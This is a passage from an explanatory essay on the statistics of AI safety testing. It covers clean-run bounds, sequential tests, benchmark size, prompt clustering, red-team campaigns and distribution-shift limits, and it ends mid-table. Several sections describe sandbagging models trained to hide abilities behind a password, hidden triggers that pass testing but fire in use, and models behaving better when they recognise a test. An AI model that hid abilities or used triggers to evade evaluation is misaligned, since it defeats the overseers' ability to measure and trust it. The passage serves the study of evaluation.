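A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution over all possible values of the rate p. A common choice is the beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose density is proportional to p^(a−1)(1 − p)^(b−1). Each clean trial multiplies the density by 1 − p, so after n clean trials the distribution is Beta(a, b + n). The prior has roughly the same effect as having already seen a failures in a + b trials.

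Under the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely before testing. After n clean trials, the probability that the rate is above ε is (1 − ε)^(n+1). This is the clean-run formula with n + 1 in place of n, so the 95% limit is about 3/(n + 1). The evaluator can say that the rate is below this limit with 95% probability, provided they believe the prior.

Few people would accept a uniform prior, which assigns a 50% probability that a model misbehaves in more than half of all trials. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show that other standard priors give very different upper limits when the data contain no events. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), is also meant to represent ignorance, but its limit is about 1.9/n. With a Beta(a, a) prior, the limit approaches zero as a shrinks. In most problems, the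 data soon outweigh such differences between priors, but the differences persist when no events occur, however many tests are run.

Winkler and colleagues take their main example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. An old contrast agent is known to cause a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new agent has caused none in 167. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% on the new agent's risk, which is hardly useful because it is twelve times the old agent's risk. Winkler and colleagues instead choose a prior with an average risk equal to the old agent's and a 95% chance that the new risk is below 0.75%. With the same 167 patients, the upper limit falls to 0.11%.

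That prior, Beta(0.042, 27.96), implies a chance of about two in three that the new agent's risk is below one in a million, before any patient has received it. Someone who checked only the prior's average and 95% point could easily miss how strong this assumption is.

A safety tester may also be tempted to use a favourable prior in place of trials. With a Beta(1, b) prior, the 95% upper limit on the behaviour's rate after n trials without it is about 3/(n + b). A developer who sets b at 2,000 because earlier models in the series behaved well is counting about 2,000 trials that nobody ran on the new model. That may be reasonable if the new model differs little from its predecessors, but a regulator who doubts this can ask the developer to run those trials.

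Winkler and colleagues also warn against using an upper limit as if it were a best estimate. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affects about 1 baby in 250,000. Using the rule of three's upper limit of 3/13,000 as the false-positive rate gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder. Winkler and colleagues' own estimate of the rate, 1 in 14,000, gave 5.3%. The cautious upper limit had made the positive result look less serious. An evaluator could make the same mistake when interpreting the first alarm from a monitor that has never raised a false one.

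Combining several limits also makes an estimate more cautious. If harm requires two rare failures in a row, multiplying their 95% limits gives a higher risk estimate than 95% confidence requires. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes this point in its criticism of the rule of three.

### Stopping early and carrying on

Testers usually see results as they come in, and they can safely stop a test once its outcome is settled. This happens at the first failure in a clean-run test, and at failure k + 1 in a test that allows k failures. *Early Detection of Treatments Side Effect* (2024) applies this rule to vaccination, where the average number of patients until that point is (k + 1)/p. A model that misbehaves in 1% of trials would on average fail a 3,000-trial clean-run test after 100 trials.

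Extending a test after a disappointing result makes an unsafe model more likely to pass. Suppose a tester plans 3,000 trials and sees one failure. They extend the run to 4,700, where the table allows one failure, and if necessary to 6,300 and then 7,800. A model at the threshold would have about a 5% chance of passing at any one of these sizes, but with four opportunities its overall chance is about 11%. If the tester keeps extending the run indefinitely, the model will eventually pass.

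In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test, which lets the tester check the results after every trial. The tester chooses two rates: the threshold, ε, and a lower rate that a good model ought to achieve, such as ε/10. After each trial, they calculate how many times more probable the results so far are under the lower rate than under ε. With a threshold of 1 in 1,000 and a lower rate of 1 in 10,000, each clean trial raises this ratio by 0.09% and each failure divides it by about ten. The tester certifies the model when the ratio reaches 1/δ, which is 20 at 95% confidence.

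Checking the ratio repeatedly does no harm here because, when the model's true rate is ε, the ratio's expected value stays at 1 however long the test runs. The chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 1 in 20, and that chance is even smaller for models with higher rates.

With no failures, the ratio reaches 20 after 3,327 trials. Each failure adds about 2,560 trials, compared with 1,750 for the first failure in a test of fixed size. In exchange, the tester doesn't have to decide in advance how many failures to allow. In Wald's test, the tester also rejects the model if the ratio falls to a lower limit. With that limit at 1/20, two failures in the first 1,500 trials are enough to reject the model.

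Wald's method needs about 4,500 trials on average for a model whose failure rate is a tenth of the threshold, if the tester uses only the upper limit. A fixed-size test has to allow two failures and run for 6,300 trials to give the same model at least a 95% chance of passing. Wald's method therefore needs about 29% fewer trials on average.

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) applies this method to AI evaluation. It treats the claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability as a one-sided test of whether the model's success rate is below a threshold. Its sequential procedure uses up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. For experiments in general, *A Modified Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (2018) reports savings of 20% to 30% in tests at the 5% significance level when the effect under study does not exist, and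 more than half at the 0.5% level.

These savings are relative to fixed tests that tolerate some failures. If a model never shows the capability, no valid test can be much shorter than the ordinary clean-run test.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also applied their methods to published evaluations. They found that several widely cited reports that a model lacks a dangerous capability were statistically underpowered at the thresholds their policy claims imply. For example, 100 trials with no successes bound the rate only at about 3%. A model with a rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce no successes in 100 trials 90% of the time, so such a run provides almost no evidence about whether a model meets a threshold that low.

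### Several behaviours at once

Evaluators usually test for more than one behaviour. They can grade the same 3,000 answers for help with weapons, fraud and a dozen other things, but the chance that at least one certificate is wrong grows with the number of certificates. The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of behaviours, m, just as a developer can divide it among several attempts. For 20 behaviours at a threshold of 1 in 1,000, each certificate again needs about 6,000 clean trials.

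The evaluator needs the correction if they issue a separate certificate for each behaviour that passes and drop the ones that fail. They don't need it if they make a single claim that all 20 rates are below the threshold, and make it only when all 20 pass. That claim is wrong only if at least one behaviour has a rate at or above the threshold, and such a behaviour has at most a 5% chance of passing.

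If none of the 20 behaviours appears in 3,000 trials, the evaluator can define a failure as any of the 20 and make the even stronger claim that their combined rate is at most 1 in 1,000.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi give a second correction, from the statistician R. J. Simes. For each behaviour, the tester calculates the probability of a result this good if the rate were at the threshold, then sorts these probabilities from smallest to largest. With the Bonferroni correction, the tester compares the smallest with δ/m. With the Simes correction, the tester also compares the second smallest with 2δ/m, the third with 3δ/m and so on, and accepts if any is low enough. This makes it easier to pass when several behaviours give good results, but on its own it establishes only that at least one rate is below the threshold. It also requires that the results be independent or tend to rise and fall together.

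### Self-driving cars

Kalra and Paddock applied the clean-run formula to self-driving cars, with one mile as the trial. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A developer would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its self-driving cars are no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Google's test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles at the time.

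Testing for more common harms takes far fewer miles. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough, and the same fleet could drive them in two months. Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers is much harder. If they caused 20% fewer deaths, the fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years, to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it. For a 5% improvement, it would have to drive 215 billion miles.

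The robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, just short of the 275 million. This mileage is not enough to certify the death rate, because the calculation works only if the cars caused no deaths, and human drivers at the 2013 rate would have caused about three over that distance. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because it considers its mileage too low for a statistical comparison.

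Waymo also pools mileage from many software releases to keep the sample large, but the 275-million-mile figure assumes one unchanging system. Lorenzo Strigini defends the RAND argument in a mailing-list exchange that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, and says it assumes that neither the car nor the way people use it changes. Strigini adds that the long wait applies when accident-free driving is the only evidence of safety.

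The mileage is already sufficient for serious injuries. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 for human drivers in the same areas. The table for tests with failures gives an upper limit of 7.8 divided by 271 million, or about one such crash per 35 million miles, while the human rate is about one per 5 million. Because the figures pool releases, this limit describes the fleet's history and may not hold for the newest version.

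In an independent study of about 50 million driverless miles, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports a crash rate 68% lower overall, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

### Aircraft software

Aviation has stricter targets than road traffic. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a flight-control system that is allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or one failure in ten billion hours. At that rate, a tester with a single unit would wait 1.14 million years on average for the first failure, and one with 10,000 units would wait 114 years. Showing with 95% confidence that the system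 meets the target would take three times as long, with no failures. Such systems were so expensive that testers could rarely run more than ten.

Language models are easier to test in bulk. In mid-2025, ChatGPT took little more than a day to receive three billion messages, though someone would still have to judge whether each answer was dangerous.

Butler and Finelli of NASA examined whether engineers could avoid the long test by extrapolating from the debugging process. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 repairs. But the later bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of running the program. The claim would also depend on the trend continuing at failure rates where nobody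 had observed it.

Engineers also hoped to reach the target with redundancy. Three teams write separate versions of the program, and the system uses the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two or more fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts.

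Testing can reveal such a link between failures only when they are fairly common. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours, with joint failures once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure, and an engineer who took this as evidence of independence would calculate a joint failure rate more than 300 times too low.

An AI developer makes the same assumption when they multiply a model's failure rate by the share of dangerous answers that its output filter misses. A request disguised well enough to get past the model may also produce an answer that gets past the filter. The developer can avoid the assumption by testing the model and filter together, but the combined system then needs the full 3/ε trials.

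Butler and Finelli concluded that the industry had to either lower its reliability targets or give up on demonstrating them by experiment. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise found that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest".

Aviation regulators kept the target but relied on other evidence. Their rules require catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", which means about one in a billion per flight hour. In a reply to comments on a 2016 rule proposal, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, explained that for development errors it translates this target into a level of confidence in the development process. The more serious the consequences of an error, the more rigorously the manufacturer has to specify, review and test the design. Guidance from the American regulator, the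 FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, also covers acceptable methods of development assurance. An aircraft maker can therefore meet the requirement without measuring how often its software fails.

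## What published safety test suites can certify

Most published safety results come from ready-made suites of a few hundred prompts, far fewer than the 3,000 clean trials needed to certify a rate below 1 in 1,000. Kaur used the clean-run formula to calculate how often a model with a given rate of harmful answers would pass each of eight widely used suites. The table covers five of them.

| Suite | Prompts | Chance of a clean run at a rate of 1 in 1,000 | Chance at 1 in 100 | 95% upper limit after a clean run |
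|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 77.9% | 8.1% | 1.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 73.1% | 4.3% | 0.95% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 67.0% | 1.8% | 0.75% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 59.4% | 0.5% | 0.57% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 12.2% | below 0.1% | 0.14% |

AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT are collections of harmful requests. A model that gives a harmful answer to 1 such request in 1,000 would pass all 520 AdvBench prompts more often than not. With 95% confidence, a perfect score shows only that the rate is below 0.57%, or about 1 in 174.

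The other two suites are XSTest, which checks how often a model mistakenly refuses harmless prompts, and SafetyBench, a multiple-choice quiz (the figure is for a Chinese subset). Neither measures harmful answers. Kaur includes them because people cite all eight suites to support the same kind of claim about deployment. Without them, the largest suite in the table has 520 prompts.

These suites are large enough to test for common behaviours. Certifying a rate below 1 in 100 takes 299 prompts with no failures, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many prompts. Kaur uses this to argue against the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. But a model that fails on 1 in 10,000 prompts would pass even a 2,100-prompt suite 81% of the time.

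Researchers often use only part of a suite. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux et al., 2025) describes published evaluations with as few as 40 or 50 prompts. If a model shows no dangerous behaviour on 40 prompts, the 95% upper bound on its rate of that behaviour is still 7.2%. The paper also notes that publications rarely report any uncertainty, and that key results in one prominent 2024 paper would have been inconclusive if it had used only public datasets.

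Safety announcements often compare two models, which takes more data than certifying one. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the rate of harmful answers from 1% to 0.5% takes about 3,700 prompts per model. With AdvBench, the chance is 23%. In its announcement *Claude 2*, Anthropic described the model as "2x better" than Claude 1.3 at giving harmless responses to a large set of harmful prompts. On a few hundred prompts, a fall from eight harmful answers to four could easily be due to chance.

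Differences in method can also hide a real difference between models. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on one Llama model and varied only minor details, such as the chat template and the numerical precision. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published conclusions about attack success rest on comparing rates that were measured in different ways.

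### How much evidence a clean run provides

Kaur also calculates how far a clean run should change an evaluator's mind. The calculation compares two hypotheses: the model's rate is p, which is too high, or it is rp, which is acceptable. The default is r = 0.5, because safety reports most often claim to have halved a rate. The likelihood ratio for n clean trials is

Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^n.

The evaluator multiplies the odds that the model is too dangerous by the ratio Λ, so a Λ of 1 is no evidence either way. For a clean run on AdvBench, Λ is 0.77 when the two rates being compared are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000. An evaluator who began at even odds would still put the chance that the model has the higher rate at 44%.

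For small p, Λ is close to e^(−np(1−r)). An evaluator who wants Λ to be at most τ, and can afford at most N trials, therefore needs p to be above roughly

ln(1/τ) / (N(1 − r)).

This is the boundary in Kaur's main theorems. With N = 100,000, r = 0.5 and τ = 0.5, it is about 1 in 72,000. If a behaviour is rarer than that, no suite within the budget can halve the odds, however varied its prompts.

The boundary depends heavily on those three choices. If the acceptable model never misbehaves (r = 0), the boundary drops to 1 in 144,000. If the acceptable rate is 90% of the unsafe one, it rises to 1 in 14,400. Kaur derives τ from how bad each kind of mistake would be. A regulator who starts at even odds, and considers an unsafe release a hundred times as bad as a delay, needs τ = 0.01, which puts the boundary at about 1 in 11,000. The ordinary 95% certificate doesn't involve r, and 100,000 clean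 trials support it for rates down to 1 in 33,000.

The ceiling of 100,000 trials is an assumption about budgets, and developers have since exceeded it. Williams and colleagues used about 700,000 ChatGPT replies, and a run of that length with no failures would move the default boundary to about 1 in 500,000. So the theorem shows only that certifying rarer behaviours takes more trials than Kaur assumed anyone would run, not that it is impossible.

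The paper shows that a clean run can be stronger evidence than a single harmful output. When a suite of 520 prompts is used to compare two candidate rates, one twice the other, this happens if the higher rate is above about 1 in 750. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, for example, the worse model would average 5.2 harmful outputs and the better one 2.6, so a result of zero or one favours the better model. Zero cuts the odds of the worse model by a factor of about 14, and one cuts them by a factor of about 7. A single harmful output counts against the model only if the higher rate is below about 1 in 375.

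### Prompts that fail together

All these figures depend on the assumption that the prompts are independent. But test suite writers often reuse a template ("write a tutorial on how to…") and change the topic. A model that has learned to refuse the template will refuse most of its versions, and a model that complies with it may comply with many of them.

Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, measured how repetitive two of the suites are. At a similarity threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of AdvBench prompts are nearly identical to another prompt in the suite. At a looser threshold of 0.85, about 11% have no near-duplicate, compared with almost 94% in an equally large sample of school maths problems. HarmBench is much less repetitive, with 16% duplicates at the 0.85 threshold, but that is still more than the 3.5% in the matching maths sample.

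Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) credits it to Leslie Kish's work of 1965. The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between clusters, which here are templates. It is 0 if prompts from one template are no more alike in their results than any others, and 1 if they all pass or all fail together. With m prompts per template, clustering multiplies the variance of the measured rate by the design effect,

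1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The effective sample size is n divided by the design effect. With 25 prompts per template and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so a suite of 500 prompts from 20 such templates is equivalent to about 147 independent prompts.

Kaur advises against putting the effective sample size of 147 into the exact formula for a clean run, which would give an upper limit of 2.0%. The exact interval is defined for a whole number of independent trials, whereas an effective sample size only corrects the variance. The variance depends heavily on templates that fail many times, but a single failure in any template is enough to stop a run from being clean.

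A beta-binomial model accounts for this by giving each template its own failure rate, drawn from a Beta(a, b) distribution with mean p and a + b = 1/ρ − 1. Prompts within a template then fail independently at that rate. The probability that all m prompts from one template give clean results is the product of (b + i)/(a + b + i) for i from 0 to m − 1. For 20 templates, the evaluator raises this probability to the 20th power and finds the p at which the result equals 5%.

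| Method, for 500 clean prompts from 20 templates with ρ = 0.1 | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|
| Treat all prompts as independent | 0.6% |
| Beta-binomial model | 1.2% |
| Exact interval with the reduced n of 147 | 2.0% |

The shortcut overcorrects here, but the beta-binomial limit still depends on an assumed pattern of failures. For example, if each template either never works or works on about one prompt in nine, the same ρ gives a limit of 1.7%.

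A run with no failures also provides no estimate of ρ, because it can't show whether failures cluster. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which add up how far the results within each cluster deviate together from the average. This works well when a model fails some of the prompts, but if it fails none, every deviation is zero and so is the standard error. The evaluator then has to take ρ from another source, such as an earlier model that failed more often, or assume the worst case, ρ = 1. In that case the 20 templates count as 20 trials, and the limit is 14%.

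Even when a test suite records failures, clustered standard errors are too small if there are few clusters, as *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) points out. The paper also notes that some benchmarks take most of their problems from two to ten sources.

Measured values of ρ vary widely. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts and found a ρ of 0.258, so its 2,400 answers carry as much information as 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule and a ρ of about 0.9, so its thousands of questions carry as much information as about 130 independent ones.

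Very large clusters make even a tiny correlation matter. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared pairs of models on a test with 14 subjects and about 859 questions per subject. The median ρ was only 0.001, but it nearly doubled the number of questions needed, and for one pair that number rose by a factor of 31.5.

None of these three studies measured dangerous answers, so they don't give a value of ρ for AdvBench, but they show that a guess of 0.1 could be far too high or far too low. Some safety researchers already allow for clustering. For example, *ShallowDefend* (2026) uses 3,738 dialogues to test a defence against multi-turn attacks. It reports an interval for every safety rate and groups the dialogues by behaviour when it averages across suites.

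### What counts as one trial

Sampling several answers to the same prompt also creates clusters, and makes it unclear whether to count prompts or responses. According to Kaur, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 describes a test on 328 held-out prompts with five responses to each. In four cases, the grader rated the model's response more harmful than a fixed refusal.

If each prompt counts as one trial, there were 4 failures in 328, and the two-sided 95% interval for the failure rate is 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive individual responses, so the rate per response matters too, and Anthropic graded 1,640 responses. If a prompt counted as a failure whenever at least one of its responses did, between 4 and 20 responses were harmful, which is 0.24% to 1.2% of the sample before allowing for chance. According to the card, about half the responses to one of the four prompts showed the problem,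 so the failures were not spread evenly.

Both units are valid, but the rate per prompt describes someone who asks five times and keeps the worst answer, while the rate per response describes someone who asks once. The difference can be large. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a manual check of 50 harmful goals in which about 42% had at least one success among 100 attempts, without any prompt designed as an attack. A tester who tried each goal once could have seen far fewer successes.

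Repeated grading doesn't create new trials either. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), AI graders judged each item ten times. The judgments were so correlated (ρ between 0.50 and 0.93) that ten were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. The effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, so at these values even unlimited regrading is worth at most two independent judgments.

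Developers could settle most of these questions by publishing their counts. Kaur reviewed nine public documents on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Only one result included exact counts of both harmful cases and trials, and none included the information needed to correct for clustering. The newest document dates from May 2025, so the review provides little evidence about current practice.

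### Failed attacks and positive controls

The choice of unit matters most for adaptive attacks, where a whole campaign counts as one trial, however many probes it contains. For a second trial, Kaur requires the testers to start again with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over from the first.

Campaigns are expensive, but a single one can provide a lot of evidence. Suppose a campaign succeeds against an unsafe model with probability q₁ and against an acceptable one with probability q₀. A failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀), which is one ninth when q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1. A fixed suite would need about 4,400 prompts, none producing the dangerous behaviour, to shift the odds by the same factor between a model with a rate of 1 in 1,000 and one with a rate of 1 in 2,000.

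A high success rate alone doesn't make a campaign's failure to break a model strong evidence that the model is acceptable. If the campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, one failure reduces the odds that the model is unsafe by only a third, and five failures together are weaker evidence than a single failure of the first campaign. This is why Kaur considers attack success rates a poor measure of a red team's value.

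These figures are illustrations, and they make the evidence look stronger than it is. On the first set of numbers, five failed campaigns cut the odds by a factor of about 59,000. But the clean-run formula, which makes no assumption about q₁ and q₀, only puts an upper limit of 45% on the campaign's success rate against this model. Nearly all the extra confidence comes from assuming that the true success rate is either 90% or 10%. A model that such campaigns break 30% of the time fits neither hypothesis and would survive five of them about one time in six.

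The evaluator also has to know q₁, because a campaign may fail only because the attackers lacked skill. Measuring q₁ requires a positive control, a reference model known to have the dangerous behaviour. If the attackers can't find the behaviour there, their failure to find it in the real target is no reassurance. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them.

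*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) shows what controls can look like. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test. One team trained models to do badly unless the prompt contained a password, and another team had to identify which models were hiding abilities. Each password-trained model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some task when given the password, which showed that it had the ability. The first team could also supply harmless models designed to look suspicious, so the second team would do badly if it flagged every model. The models with hidden abilities provide a measure of q₁, and the harmless models provide a measure of q₀.

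The evaluator also needs many reference models as controls. If a campaign finds the behaviour in all ten reference models, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that q₁ is above 74%. The reference models must also resemble the target. The measured q₁ would be too high if behaviours that researchers planted are easier to find than ones that arose in training, or if the target recognises the test and behaves better because of it.

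### Benchmark prompts and ordinary queries

A clean run on a test suite limits the rate of dangerous behaviour in real use only if the suite's prompts are representative of what users send. Kaur compared the test suites AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. Kaur compared the prompts first by their words and then by their meaning, using a neural network that places texts with similar meanings close together.

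On a scale where identical texts score 1, the average similarity between benchmark prompts was 0.18 by the first method and 0.19 by the second. Their average similarity to user queries was less than a third of that, at 0.057 and 0.055. By two other distance measures, AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other as from the user queries, so a model that passes both has passed tests of two different populations.

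Part of this gap was inevitable. Users ask about everything from recipes to tax returns, so prompts on a narrow subject will resemble each other more than they resemble user queries. Suite makers also want their prompts to differ from ordinary ones, since a random sample of queries would contain few dangerous requests. If 1 user request in 1,000 were dangerous, and those requests resembled AdvBench's, a clean run on AdvBench's 520 prompts would bound the rate of harmful answers to dangerous requests at about 1 in 174,000 of all requests. That bound is far stronger than 520 random queries could give. The calculation requires the share of requests that are dangerous and evidence that they resemble AdvBench's, and measuring a suite's distance from ordinary queries provides neither.

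Kaur likewise says that the measurements show the two suites don't represent ordinary traffic, but that a suite could differ greatly from ordinary traffic and still closely resemble what attackers send. Testing whether these suites do would require a large public collection of real attacks. Kaur knows of none and thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the existing suites.

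## Proofs about inputs the test does not represent

A test run with no dangerous behaviour bounds the rate of that behaviour in use only if the evaluator can assume something about how the deployment distribution, P, relates to the test distribution, Q. Theorists have worked out how strong that assumption must be, and what a hidden trigger or an attacker can cause without it.

### A clean run alone limits nothing in use

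Suppose one model never misbehaves, and a second gives the same replies except on a set S of inputs, where it always misbehaves. For example, S could be all requests in Zulu, if the developer tests the model only in English and then sells it in a Zulu-language app. The test contains no inputs from S and users send only inputs from S, so Q(S) = 0 and P(S) = 1.

Any test result is equally likely for the bad model and the harmless one, so every procedure certifies them equally often. A valid procedure certifies the bad model with probability at most δ, so it certifies the harmless one with probability at most δ too. At 95% confidence, it would reject the harmless model at least 19 times out of 20. This holds for any number of trials, so a larger test doesn't help.

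Both models treat a given prompt the same way in the test and in use, so assuming this consistency isn't enough. Under this assumption, which researchers call covariate shift, P and Q differ in which inputs occur, but the correct label for each input stays the same. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that a learner who relies on it can fail completely. In the paper's simplest example, the inputs are evenly spaced points on a line. The training data contain every second point, all labelled 0, and in use the learner meets only the points in between, all labelled 1. A rule that is perfect on the training data can be wrong on almost every new point, however closely the two sets of points are interleaved.

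Their theorems cover learners who have labelled examples from Q but only unlabelled inputs from P. For such a learner, covariate shift is not enough even with one further assumption, either that the two sets of inputs are similar or that a single rule does well on both. Labelled examples from P would solve the problem, and an evaluator can obtain them by running the model on real users' prompts and grading the replies.

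### Two assumptions that link the test to use

Suppose no input is more than c times as likely under P, the distribution in use, as under Q, the test distribution. Then any set of inputs is at most c times as likely in use as in the test, and so is the dangerous behaviour. To certify that the rate in use is below ε, the evaluator has to show that the rate in the test is below ε/c, which takes about 3c/ε trials without the dangerous behaviour. With c = 100 and a threshold of 1 in 1,000, that is 300,000 trials instead of 3,000.

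The factor c is unavoidable if the evaluator knows nothing else. If Zulu makes up 1 in 100,000 test prompts and 1 in 1,000 user prompts, a model that misbehaves only in Zulu can reach the threshold rate of misbehaviour in use, yet it would pass a test of 3,000 prompts 97% of the time.

An evaluator who knows the ratio P(x)/Q(x) for every prompt x can avoid most of the model runs. They draw 300,000 prompts from Q, keep each one with probability P(x)/(100 · Q(x)), and run the model only on the roughly 3,000 that remain, which are a random sample from P. In practice, evaluators cannot find these ratios by counting prompts in a sample from each distribution, because most long prompts occur only once.

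The other link uses the total variation distance, τ, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of inputs. The rate in use is at most the rate under Q plus τ. The evaluator therefore needs about 3/(ε − τ) clean trials, and no number of trials is enough if τ is ε or more.

| What the evaluator knows | 95% limit on the rate in use after n clean trials | Clean trials to certify 1 in 1,000 |
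|---|---|---|
| P and Q are the same | 3/n | about 3,000 |
| No input is more than 100 times as likely in use | 300/n | about 300,000 |
| Total variation distance is at most 1 in 2,000 | 3/n + 0.05% | about 6,000 |
| Total variation distance is at most 1 in 100 | 3/n + 1% | no number is enough |

Leaving out the languages that 1% of users write in is enough to make the distance between the two distributions at least 1 in 100. For a threshold of one in a million, they would have to give every set of inputs the same probability to within one in a million.

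### What the theory of domain adaptation adds

Domain adaptation is the study of learning from one distribution to predict on another, such as training a spam filter on existing users' email and giving it to a new user. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) proves a general version of the total variation bound. A rule's error on the new distribution is at most its error on the source distribution, plus the distance between the distributions, plus a term for any difference in how the two are labelled. The last term is zero if the evaluator keeps the same model and grader. The paper's distance is twice the total variation, so the direct total variation bound is tighter.

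They also point out that nobody can estimate this distance accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. If two samples of long prompts have no prompt in common, the distributions they came from might be identical or might not overlap at all.

One solution is to compare the test and user distributions only on sets of inputs that a limited class of rules can pick out. In practice, the evaluator trains a classifier to tell test prompts from user prompts, and the worse it does, the closer the two distributions are in this sense. If the class has finite VC dimension, unlabelled samples are enough to estimate this distance. The resulting bound also includes a term λ, the lowest combined error that any single rule in the class achieves on the two distributions.

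λ makes the bound useless for an evaluator with one fixed model. The only rule in the class is "this model never misbehaves", so λ is the model's misbehaviour rate under Q plus its rate under P. The upper bound on the rate under P is then that same rate plus twice the rate under Q, which holds for every model. A richer class might have a smaller λ, but estimating it would require labelled examples from P.

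The bound also includes an allowance for sampling error, and getting it below 1 in 1,000 takes more than 700 million unlabelled prompts from each distribution, even for a class with VC dimension 1. An evaluator with just 3,000 random user prompts could instead run the model on them and grade the replies. Domain adaptation is useful when labels are expensive, but a safety evaluator's main difficulty before release is that the future prompts do not exist yet.

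### Triggers that are rare in tests and common in use

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, quantifies the two-model argument. One example is a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow, bought by someone who lives where it snows all winter. A black-box tester, who sees only the system's outputs, compares a safe model with an unsafe one that differs only on inputs containing a trigger. Let t be the share of test inputs that contain the trigger and u the share of inputs in use that do. (Srivastava calls these ε and δ.) For simplicity, suppose the unsafe model always misbehaves on the trigger and neither model misbehaves otherwise.

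The passive bound covers a tester who draws n random inputs from Q and then estimates the rate in use. With probability (1 − t)^n, none of the inputs contains the trigger, and the results look the same for both models. The tester then has to give the same estimate for both, although the true rates are 0 and u. The two errors therefore add up to at least u and average at least u/2. Srivastava's proof is slightly looser and shows that the expected error is at least (u/4)(1 − t)^n for the worse of the two models.

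Suppose the trigger appears in 1 in 100,000 test inputs and 1 in 10 inputs in use, and the tester runs 3,000 trials. The unsafe model passes 97% of the time. The tester can correctly certify that the model's misbehaviour rate under Q is below 1 in 1,000, because it is 1 in 100,000. But in use the model misbehaves on 1 in 10 inputs, a hundred times the threshold. Srivastava's formula gives an expected error of at least 2.4 percentage points, and the direct argument gives 4.9.

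Srivastava's query count is the clean-run formula applied to finding a trigger. The tester needs about 3/t random trials, or 300,000 in the example, for a 95% chance of finding at least one trigger.

A tester can also be adaptive, choosing each input in light of earlier replies. For this case, Srivastava picks the trigger inputs at random, so the next query hits one with probability t whatever the tester has learned. The chance of any hit in n queries is then at most nt, and the expected error is at least (t/4)(1 − nt). In the example, this lower bound is only about 2 in a million, which hardly matters at a threshold of 1 in 1,000. The bound uses t instead of u because randomly chosen triggers also make up, on average, a share t of the inputs in use. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an adaptive tester can badly underestimate the rate in use, as Srivastava acknowledges.

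Srivastava's computational result gets a large gap between t and u by assuming that the people who send inputs when the model is in use have a secret. It relies on trapdoor one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a key. Every input in use can then be a trigger, while no efficient tester without the key can tell the safe model from the unsafe one noticeably better than chance. The result fails if the tester can compute the function in its easy direction, because they could then make triggers.

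| Result | In the example | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
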